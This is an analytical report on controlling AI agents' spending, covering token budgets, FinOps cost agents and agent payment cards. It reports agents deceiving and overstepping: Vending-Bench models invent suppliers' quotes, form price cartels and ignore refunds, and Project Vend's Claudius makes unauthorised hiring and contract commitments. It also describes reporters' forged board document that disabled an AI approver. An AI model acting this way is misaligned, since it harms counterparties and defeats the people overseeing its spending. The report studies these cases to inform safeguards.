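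The prospect of a larger allowance may also make engineers more careful, or lead them to find new ways to game the measure. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and tracked token use on internal leaderboards. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that some employees used an internal agent tool just to push up their numbers. Amazon said the figures didn't count in performance reviews, but staff believed managers looked at them. The company later withdrew the leaderboard.

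At Meta, an employee built a similar ranking of roughly 85,000 workers. According to Fortune (2026), it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. That total doesn't measure how much useful work the tokens produced.

Both leaderboards measured consumption, which is especially easy to inflate. Morley's practitioners instead combine several measures of output, including lines of code added and removed, the number and severity of faults traced to AI-assisted changes, and the amount of planned work delivered. They want a score that represents real output even when someone games it. This should help, but people can still inflate the score, because AI can add and remove lines very easily and engineers in many teams estimate how much their own work counts.

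Teams outside engineering may have nothing comparable to measure. A marketing team's AI work produces no tickets or delivery times, so a rule based on demonstrated productivity would favour engineers simply because they keep better records. Morley reports that this less measurable spending is growing fastest.

Limits can move spending instead of reducing it. IBTimes UK reports that some workers draft in Microsoft 365 Copilot because it doesn't count towards their token budgets, then switch to a paid tool for harder tasks. This saves money if the firm already pays a fixed fee for Copilot. Financial Express' *AI for everything until the hefty bill comes* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company with more than 6,000 engineers using AI coding tools daily, sets budgets for teams instead of individuals. A team budget is harder for one person to game, but one heavy user can use it up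 for everyone.

### Who decides what

The table below combines the advice in these sources with the controls from earlier sections. No organisation has published it as a standard. The business owner is the person who answers for what the agent does. At the illustrative firm, this is the purchasing manager.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who is consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total AI budget | FinOps, using leadership's plans and engineering's usage data | Finance | Engineering, procurement, business owners |
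| Token quota | Engineering | Finance and engineering together | FinOps, business owner |
| Approval threshold | Business owner | Finance | FinOps, procurement, security |
| Promotion to a higher tier | Engineering, with the agent's record | Business owner, up to a ceiling set by finance | FinOps, procurement, security |
| Emergency stop | Anyone, or the monitoring software | Whoever is on duty in engineering or security | Nobody before the stop; the business owner before a restart |
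| Review after an overrun | FinOps | Business owner, who chooses the remedy | Finance, engineering, procurement, security |

The sources disagree most about who decides the total budget. In DoiT's survey, 55% of respondents said technology leaders were accountable for AI spending and 53% said finance was, so some evidently named both. All the respondents worked in finance, and engineers might have answered differently. TechTarget's *FinOps for AI* reports that chief information or technology officers usually lead, with finance, business leaders and chief AI officers also involved. The table lists finance as the decision-maker because the budget commits the whole company's money, but a firm could reasonably let a technology chief decide within a total set by finance.

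They also differ on procurement's role. Oliver Wyman's *How procurement controls can curb rising AI spending* is written for operations and procurement chiefs, and its advice covers both supplier negotiations and rules on who may use which models. NHIMG, which publishes on the security of AI and other software identities, assigns forecasting to finance, usage metering to engineering and access rules to security. Procurement has most to contribute where there is a contract to negotiate, so the table gives it only a consulting role in decisions about the agent's authority.

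The FinOps Foundation counts non-technical employees who build AI applications as engineers for these purposes. A purchasing manager who edits the agent's prompt is doing an engineer's job and shouldn't also approve the resulting promotion alone.

### Speed and accountability

With six functions involved, decisions could become slow and nobody might feel responsible for them. DoiT says that "Shared ownership, in practice, tends to mean no ownership", and its survey gives this some support. Top executives were three times as likely as managers to say that the chief executive has the final say when departments disagree about spending. Managers who don't know who settles a dispute may let the spending continue.

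Trintech, which makes software for closing company accounts, has tried to divide the work, as its finance chief, Omar Choucair, explains in The Daily Upside's *How CFOs Can Handle Employees’ Expensive Taste in AI*. A task force with members from every department reviews AI usage each week and reports to executives every two weeks. The company also limits token spending. Choucair normally funds a project only if its supporters can describe the problem, draw the flow of data and estimate the savings.

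Choucair shares the worry about ownership. He says finance chiefs often end up with AI budgets by default, without agreement on who is responsible for the results. The article gives no figures on whether Trintech's task force has prevented overruns or delayed useful projects.

The FinOps group sets agents' spending limits in advance and revises them when they prove wrong. Software enforces the limits within seconds, and the person on duty can switch off a runaway agent. A weekly meeting would be far too slow to do this. If the illustrative retry loop cost $60 every night, it could waste $420 before the next review. Forrester's *AI Cost Management* argues similarly that clear roles and decision rights let teams act quickly on costs without slowing AI work.

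A single department can be accountable for a decision even when several are consulted. Udam Dewaraja, who co-founded the FinOps Foundation's standard for billing data, told TechTarget that each team can be accountable for its own decisions while a FinOps team is responsible for the overall process. At the illustrative firm, the purchasing manager would answer for a bad promotion even though engineering proposed it and security commented on it.

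The token quota is the exception, because finance and engineering have to agree on it. If engineering wants $150 a month for the purchasing agent and finance will allow only $100, the agent could keep running with no agreed limit while they argue. The firm should name the person who settles such a disagreement and keep the old quota in force until that person decides.

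## What has happened when AI was allowed to spend

Few firms let AI agents act on their cloud bills, although these seem a natural place to do so, because they list every charge and software can already start or stop most of the services billed. In March 2026, the FinOps Foundation reported that most organisations were not yet comfortable with agents changing live systems or deleting resources without a person's approval.

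### Agents that manage cloud costs

Oliver ranks cost-management software by how much an AI model decides and how much it may change.

| Level | What the model decides | Example | What it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; developers wrote every rule | A button that returns a fixed list of recommendations | Nothing |
| 1 | Which route a request takes | Sending easy questions to a cheaper model | Nothing |
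| 2 | What evidence to look for | Tracing a jump in spending to a change in the code | Nothing |
| 3 | How to divide a job among several AI components | An audit in which components flag odd charges and draft summaries | Drafts only |
| 4 | What to do within preset limits | Resizing a database, with a backup and a way back if it fails | Live systems, within those limits |

Only level 4 lets an agent change anything beyond a draft. Even at that level, the model can decide what to do while ordinary automation carries it out. Level 0 looks safer than it is because the scale combines two things that ExxonMobil's framework separates. A script with no AI belongs at level 0, but it can still delete every idle disk in an account if somebody wrote it to.

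AWS suggests that its customers work through four tiers instead, each with its own safeguard.

| AWS tier | What customers can automate | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-only insights | Cost reports and investigations of unusual charges | The software shows its reasoning |
| 2. Simple changes | Clearing idle storage, or blocking new servers under a budget rule | A person previews and approves each change |
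| 3. Preset rules | Recurring clean-ups under the customer's own rules | The customer decides what to exclude |
| 4. Autonomy with boundaries | Continuous monitoring, reporting and opening of tickets | Caps on the possible damage, and a way to reverse changes |

In tiers 2 and 3, the agent changes infrastructure. It has the most freedom in tier 4, where the tasks AWS lists are monitoring, reporting and asking other people to act, which can do the least damage.

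AWS's main example of tier 4 is its FinOps Agent, released as a public preview in 2026. According to AWS's *Agent guardrail controls*, the agent may look up costs, fetch savings recommendations and read its stored notes without asking anyone. It can affect other systems only by creating or commenting on issues in Jira, a work-tracking program, and by posting messages in Slack, a workplace chat service.

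The approval rules for these three actions depend on how the work starts. If a user asks in a chat for a Jira issue, the agent shows the text and waits for confirmation. If a schedule or an event triggers the work, the agent creates the issue without asking, because the user authorised it when setting up the automation. Slack messages never need approval. The agent cannot buy, resize or delete anything. AWS's description of the tiers is confusing on this point, because its example has "the agent" deleting an idle disk and restoring it from a backup. The preview's documentation lists no such action, and in AWS's other examples a separate service, Compute Optimizer, does the deleting.

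A message can still cause a loss if somebody acts on it. AWS warns that the agent may identify the wrong cause of an unusual charge. If the agent tells an engineer that a server is idle when another team depends on it, the engineer's own check is the only safeguard. One practitioner told the FinOps Foundation that 40% to almost 50% of personalised Slack messages about costs led to action. The Foundation does not report how many of those actions were right.

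### Why few teams have gone further

Oliver's explanation for slow adoption comes from conversations among practitioners, not from a count of users. In March 2026, somebody asked how to build a FinOps agent, and the only person who answered described slow progress on work well outside their own skills. Two months later, another practitioner said that few people other than vendors were building agents, and that most teams bought a tool and trusted the supplier to have solved the hard parts.

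The first of Oliver's five reasons is that the benefit is unclear, because many agents present in a chat box what practitioners can already see in a chart. The second is that agents lack context. An agent that finds a server running at 5% capacity can't tell whether the server is wasted or on standby for an emergency unless it can also read the system's design. That information is held by different teams, and security rules often prevent anyone from combining it.

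The third reason is unreliable numbers. The most detailed example built by a community member had explicit instructions never to invent figures, but it invented cost figures anyway and sometimes answered without checking the data. Oliver doesn't report how often this happened. A spending limit written in a prompt has the same weakness, and the remedy is probably similar. Ordinary software could copy each figure from the billing records, leaving the model to write only the words around it.

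The fourth reason is that many FinOps teams are themselves allowed to report waste but not to stop it. Practitioners described needing a written policy, standing authority and approval from business and security staff just to switch off development servers. A team cannot delegate authority it doesn't have, so Oliver advises listing what the team can already do without asking and allowing the agent to do nothing beyond that list. The last reason is the agent's own unpredictable running cost.

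Where agents do act, Oliver finds four patterns:

- The agent has one narrow job with a measurable result.
- Approved policy sets its limits, not the agent's own reasoning.
- If another team owns the decision, the agent collects evidence and sends it to the right person.
- Existing workflows and fixed automation carry out the approved change and record it.

A global financial services company follows the third pattern. Its agent takes a recommendation to move to a smaller server, checks the processor and network history, and files a ticket for the engineers, who make the change.

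Suppose the illustrative firm received ten proposals from an agent used this way, each to save $200 a month. An engineer paid $60 an hour who spends 15 minutes checking each one would cost the firm $150. If the engineer catches one wrong proposal and the rest are sound, the firm still saves $1,800 a month. An agent with that error rate would be a poor choice for resizing servers without review, because a single wrong change could take down a system that customers use. Oliver says that such teams have not solved the reliability problem but have "reduced how much reliability has to carry". He doesn't give their error rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

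### Company cards for agents

Purchasing agents have advanced faster, at least in the products companies sell. In August 2026, Mercury, a technology company that provides banking services to businesses, launched cards designed for AI agents. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, also offers them, as does Corpay, The Paypers reported.

The two companies with the most detailed instructions have made nearly opposite choices. The table draws on Mercury's *Agent cards* and Ramp's *Agent Cards*.

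| | Mercury | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the card | A person, in Mercury's app | The agent, at the time of purchase |
| How long it works | For repeated purchases, until a person freezes or cancels it | For one payment or 12 hours, whichever ends first |
| Spending limit | A daily, weekly or monthly total | The amount requested, within a fund that the company controls |
| Where it works | Online sellers that accept Mastercard | One seller per card, with 13 categories blocked |

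Mercury and Ramp both enforce their limits outside the agent. Mercury's agent can't raise its own limit, unfreeze its card or read the numbers of cards it hasn't been given. This caps the total loss, but a thief who obtains the card number could use it at any online seller until the limit runs out or somebody freezes the card. Mercury tells customers that once the agent has fetched the number, the number's safety depends on their own software and their AI provider. A stolen Ramp number is much less useful to a thief because it works only once, at one seller.

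PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* reports that companies can restrict sellers and spending categories on Mercury's cards, as well as limit the amount spent. But in its own instructions, Mercury describes only limits on the amount and promises more detailed controls in future. A firm that needs a list of approved sellers should test whether the card declines purchases from other sellers before giving it to an agent.

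The illustrative firm would find gaps in both products. Ramp's blocked categories include digital games, so its card could decline the $90 games subscription mentioned earlier if the seller is registered as a games shop. But Ramp doesn't yet support payments that a seller starts by charging a saved card, which affects subscriptions and recurring bills. The agent's job is to buy $40 monthly plans, so it might be unable to renew any of them. Mercury lists software subscriptions among the uses for its card, so a forgotten plan could renew for months without exceeding the limit.

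Mercury holds the customer responsible for what the agent buys, just as a company is responsible for an employee's purchases on a corporate card. The customer can dispute a charge through the normal process. Mercury treats a card number stolen by an outsider as possible fraud, but it explicitly doesn't count the customer's own agent as an outsider. If the agent misreads a request and buys the wrong plan, the customer can ask the seller for a refund but can't claim that the card was stolen.

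Neither company's instructions give the number of cards issued, the amount agents have spent with them or the share of purchases customers later disputed. Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, said customers had already been giving ordinary virtual cards to agents, according to PYMNTS. That suggests some demand but doesn't show how much. The same article's figure of more than 300,000 entrepreneurs is for Mercury's whole platform.

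PYMNTS also treats some of Ramp's results as early evidence that agent purchases can work without new approval procedures. Across 50,000 businesses, out-of-policy spending events fell by 62% over two years at companies that used agents for expense management. However, these agents check expenses and decline those that break the rules, which is a different job from choosing what to buy. Ramp claims 99% accuracy for its checking agent. If only 1% of expenses broke the rules, a program that approved everything would also be 99% accurate, so the figure means little without separate accuracy rates for expenses that followed the rules and those that broke them.

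### What finance chiefs would allow

The survey finding quoted earlier, that 52% of chief financial officers would let AI recommend changes to liquidity or payment timing, comes from a small sample. PYMNTS's *CFOs Push AI Forward but Keep a Hand on the Wheel* (2025) is based on a survey of 60 finance chiefs at American firms with revenue of at least $1 billion. They answered between 23 and 31 October 2025, months before Mercury launched its agent card, but PYMNTS still repeated the numbers in its 2026 coverage of the cards.

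The 52% figure represents 31 of 60 respondents. Even if the 60 came from a random sample of large American firms, the true share could be anywhere from about 39% to 64%. The survey did not include small companies, which are among the most likely users of a $40-a-month purchasing agent.

PYMNTS doesn't print the question it asked. In one report, the 52% would be open to autonomous AI that provides "suggestions on adjusting liquidity or payment timing". In another, PYMNTS's *CFOs Are Letting AI Into the Finance Function, Carefully* (2025), they would "allow AI to recommend" such adjustments. In both versions, the AI system only gives advice. The lower figure, fewer than one in three, is for automating "dynamic budget reallocation", where the system would move the money. Because both the task and the AI's authority differ, the gap between the figures can't show which of these the finance chiefs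 object to. It would be fairer to ask the same people whether AI may recommend a new budget and whether it may carry one out.

The same respondents were reluctant to let AI reallocate budgets, yet 43% expected this use of AI to make their work much more efficient within 12 months, according to PYMNTS. Perhaps some of them imagine an agent that prepares the new budget and a person who approves it. Of the respondents, 45% already used AI to monitor working capital and cash flows, a task that does not require letting it move money.

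### A shop run by an AI agent

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. This was the first phase of an experiment called Project Vend. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, when to reorder, what to charge and how to answer customers. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

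Claudius lost money. The steepest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a metal cube. Claudius bought a large number of them, then sold them for less than it had paid. It often quoted prices without checking its costs, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15.

Its customers were Anthropic staff, who soon found that it would give discounts to almost anyone who asked. It also gave some products away. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. This may be the most important failure of the first phase for progressive trust, because a firm can't assume that an agent has learned from the errors in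 its log if corrections don't last.

According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), by August 2025 the company had seven vending machines with more than 500 users and only a little over $14,000 in total sales. That is about $2,000 a machine, the same as the illustrative agent's monthly spending limit.

### What changed in the second phase

In the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave it better tools. The inventory system now showed what each product had cost, and Claudius could collect a customer's money before ordering. Anthropic still didn't let it pay suppliers itself, so that a person would check every purchase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on, and that the business added machines in New York and London.

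Anthropic believes procedures were among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, it had to look up both before answering. Prices rose and waiting times got longer, but both were more realistic. The illustrative firm could likewise make its agent check for a spare licence and read the renewal terms before it fills in an order.

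Seymour Cash, a second AI agent that acted as Claudius's chief executive, was much less useful. All financial decisions were supposed to need its approval. It refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and with both of these the business lost the whole price of a product, rather than part of it as with a discount. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of the chief executive.

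Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many blind spots. This supports the earlier argument against dividing requests, approvals and payments among copies of one model. Anthropic had more success with a third agent that designed and sold custom clothing, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

Anthropic replaced the models, tools and instructions at around the same time, so it isn't possible to work out how much each change contributed. Its employees also grew tired of trying to trick the shop, which would have led to fewer bad deals even if the agent's judgement had stayed the same.

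Some of the remaining errors did not involve a purchase. An engineer offered Claudius a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, starting with 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the price had reached $1 by January, the shop would have owed the engineer $140. Both AI agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's legal minimum.

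A human check on purchases would not have caught either mistake in time, because the agent was making promises that would cost money later. Colleagues stopped both because they happened to read the conversation. A firm should therefore require approval for anything that commits it to pay, including an email that accepts a supplier's terms. The simplest way to enforce this is to stop the agent from sending such emails by itself.

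Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to trick the shop's agent in their newsroom. The agent started with a balance of $1,000 and, as Futurism reported, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A second agent acted as chief executive there too. The reporters produced an official-looking document in which the company's board suspended the chief executive's power to approve anything. The chief executive accepted the document, and everything in the shop became free. An approval step is only as strong as the check on who may change it, and here anyone who could upload a document could remove it. Fixed software that accepts changes only from a named person's account would have ignored the forgery.

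In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco with an AI manager and a starting budget of $100,000.

### Simulated businesses

Experiments in real shops are slow and hard to repeat, so Andon Labs also tests agents in simulation, where no real money is at risk. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, manage stock and deal with failed deliveries, refund requests and dishonest sellers. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, the agent acts without human input and cannot reverse its payments.

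On the leaderboard quoted in the same summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with an average of $7,204 over five runs, ahead of GPT-5.4 with $6,144. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, far more than either model earned. The estimate doesn't come from people playing the simulation, so it doesn't prove that a typical manager would beat the models.

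A high score can also hide how the agent made the money. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete in the same market. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It also agreed with rivals to coordinate prices and broke 11 of these agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

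Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so the dishonesty wasn't needed to succeed in this market and may not have helped.

The invented quotes are the most worrying behaviour for a purchasing agent. Suppose the illustrative agent falsely tells a supplier that a rival has offered the same licence for $36, and the supplier lowers its price from $40 to $36. The log would show a correct product, an approved seller and a 10% saving. Nobody would correct the purchase, so the lie would improve the agent's track record. To find the lie, someone would have to compare the quotes in the agent's emails with the ones it actually received.

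Such behaviour can also return quickly. Andon Labs had seen deception in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and in Mythos Preview. In May 2026, its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that the company could find none of the earlier deception or attempts to gain power in the next model, Opus 4.8. The model still joined price cartels, though less often, and it earned less. Weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deceptive negotiation had returned. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies. In other simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

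A firm that switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 would therefore have needed to reset its agent's record.

It is less certain how well the simulations predict behaviour with real suppliers. Their instructions emphasise maximising profit, and a model may treat the exercise as a game. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a simulation from real business. TechFeed notes that in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models. The results of those tests and of the simulations could both be right if the model is honest in most situations but less so when its instructions reward only profit. An employer can reduce the risk by not giving a purchasing agent a target for savings alone.

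Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested AI agents that buy from other AI agents in a simulated market. The strongest models came close to the best possible result when the search for sellers worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality. The illustrative firm could counter this by having its software collect all the quotes and then show them to the agent in random order.

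### Losses outside experiments

Reports of agents making unauthorised purchases in ordinary business are much harder to verify than these experiments. The most relevant figures come from a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, cited in Ramp's guide to agent spending. Of the enterprises running AI agents, 65% had at least one incident involving an agent in the past year. Of those, 35% lost money directly, or about 23% of all the enterprises running agents.

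The survey figure may count incidents such as a deleted database or a night of runaway model usage as well as bad purchases, and Ramp's summary doesn't separate them or give the size of the losses. Ramp also sells the controls that its guide recommends. Even so, if the survey is roughly right, losses from agents are common enough that card issuers and insurers should be able to collect much better data on them.

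The most useful figure would be an agent's error rate before and after someone raised its spending limit, but none of these experiments, surveys or product guides includes it. Ramp's two-year comparison is about checking expenses. Project Vend compares an agent before and after many simultaneous changes, but none of them raised its spending limit. In the second phase, the agent still couldn't pay for anything without a person.

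One firm would struggle to produce this evidence alone. Suppose the illustrative firm wanted to find out whether raising the limit from $100 to $500 doubled its agent's error rate from 2% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, it would need about 1,140 purchases at each limit. At 50 purchases a month, this would take almost two years at each limit, and the firm would almost certainly have changed the model several times by then. A card issuer could do it much faster, because 200 customers, each with an agent making 50 purchases a month, would produce 10,000 purchases in a month. The issuer could ask half of these customers, chosen at random, to raise their limits and then compare the two groups' disputes, refunds and corrections.
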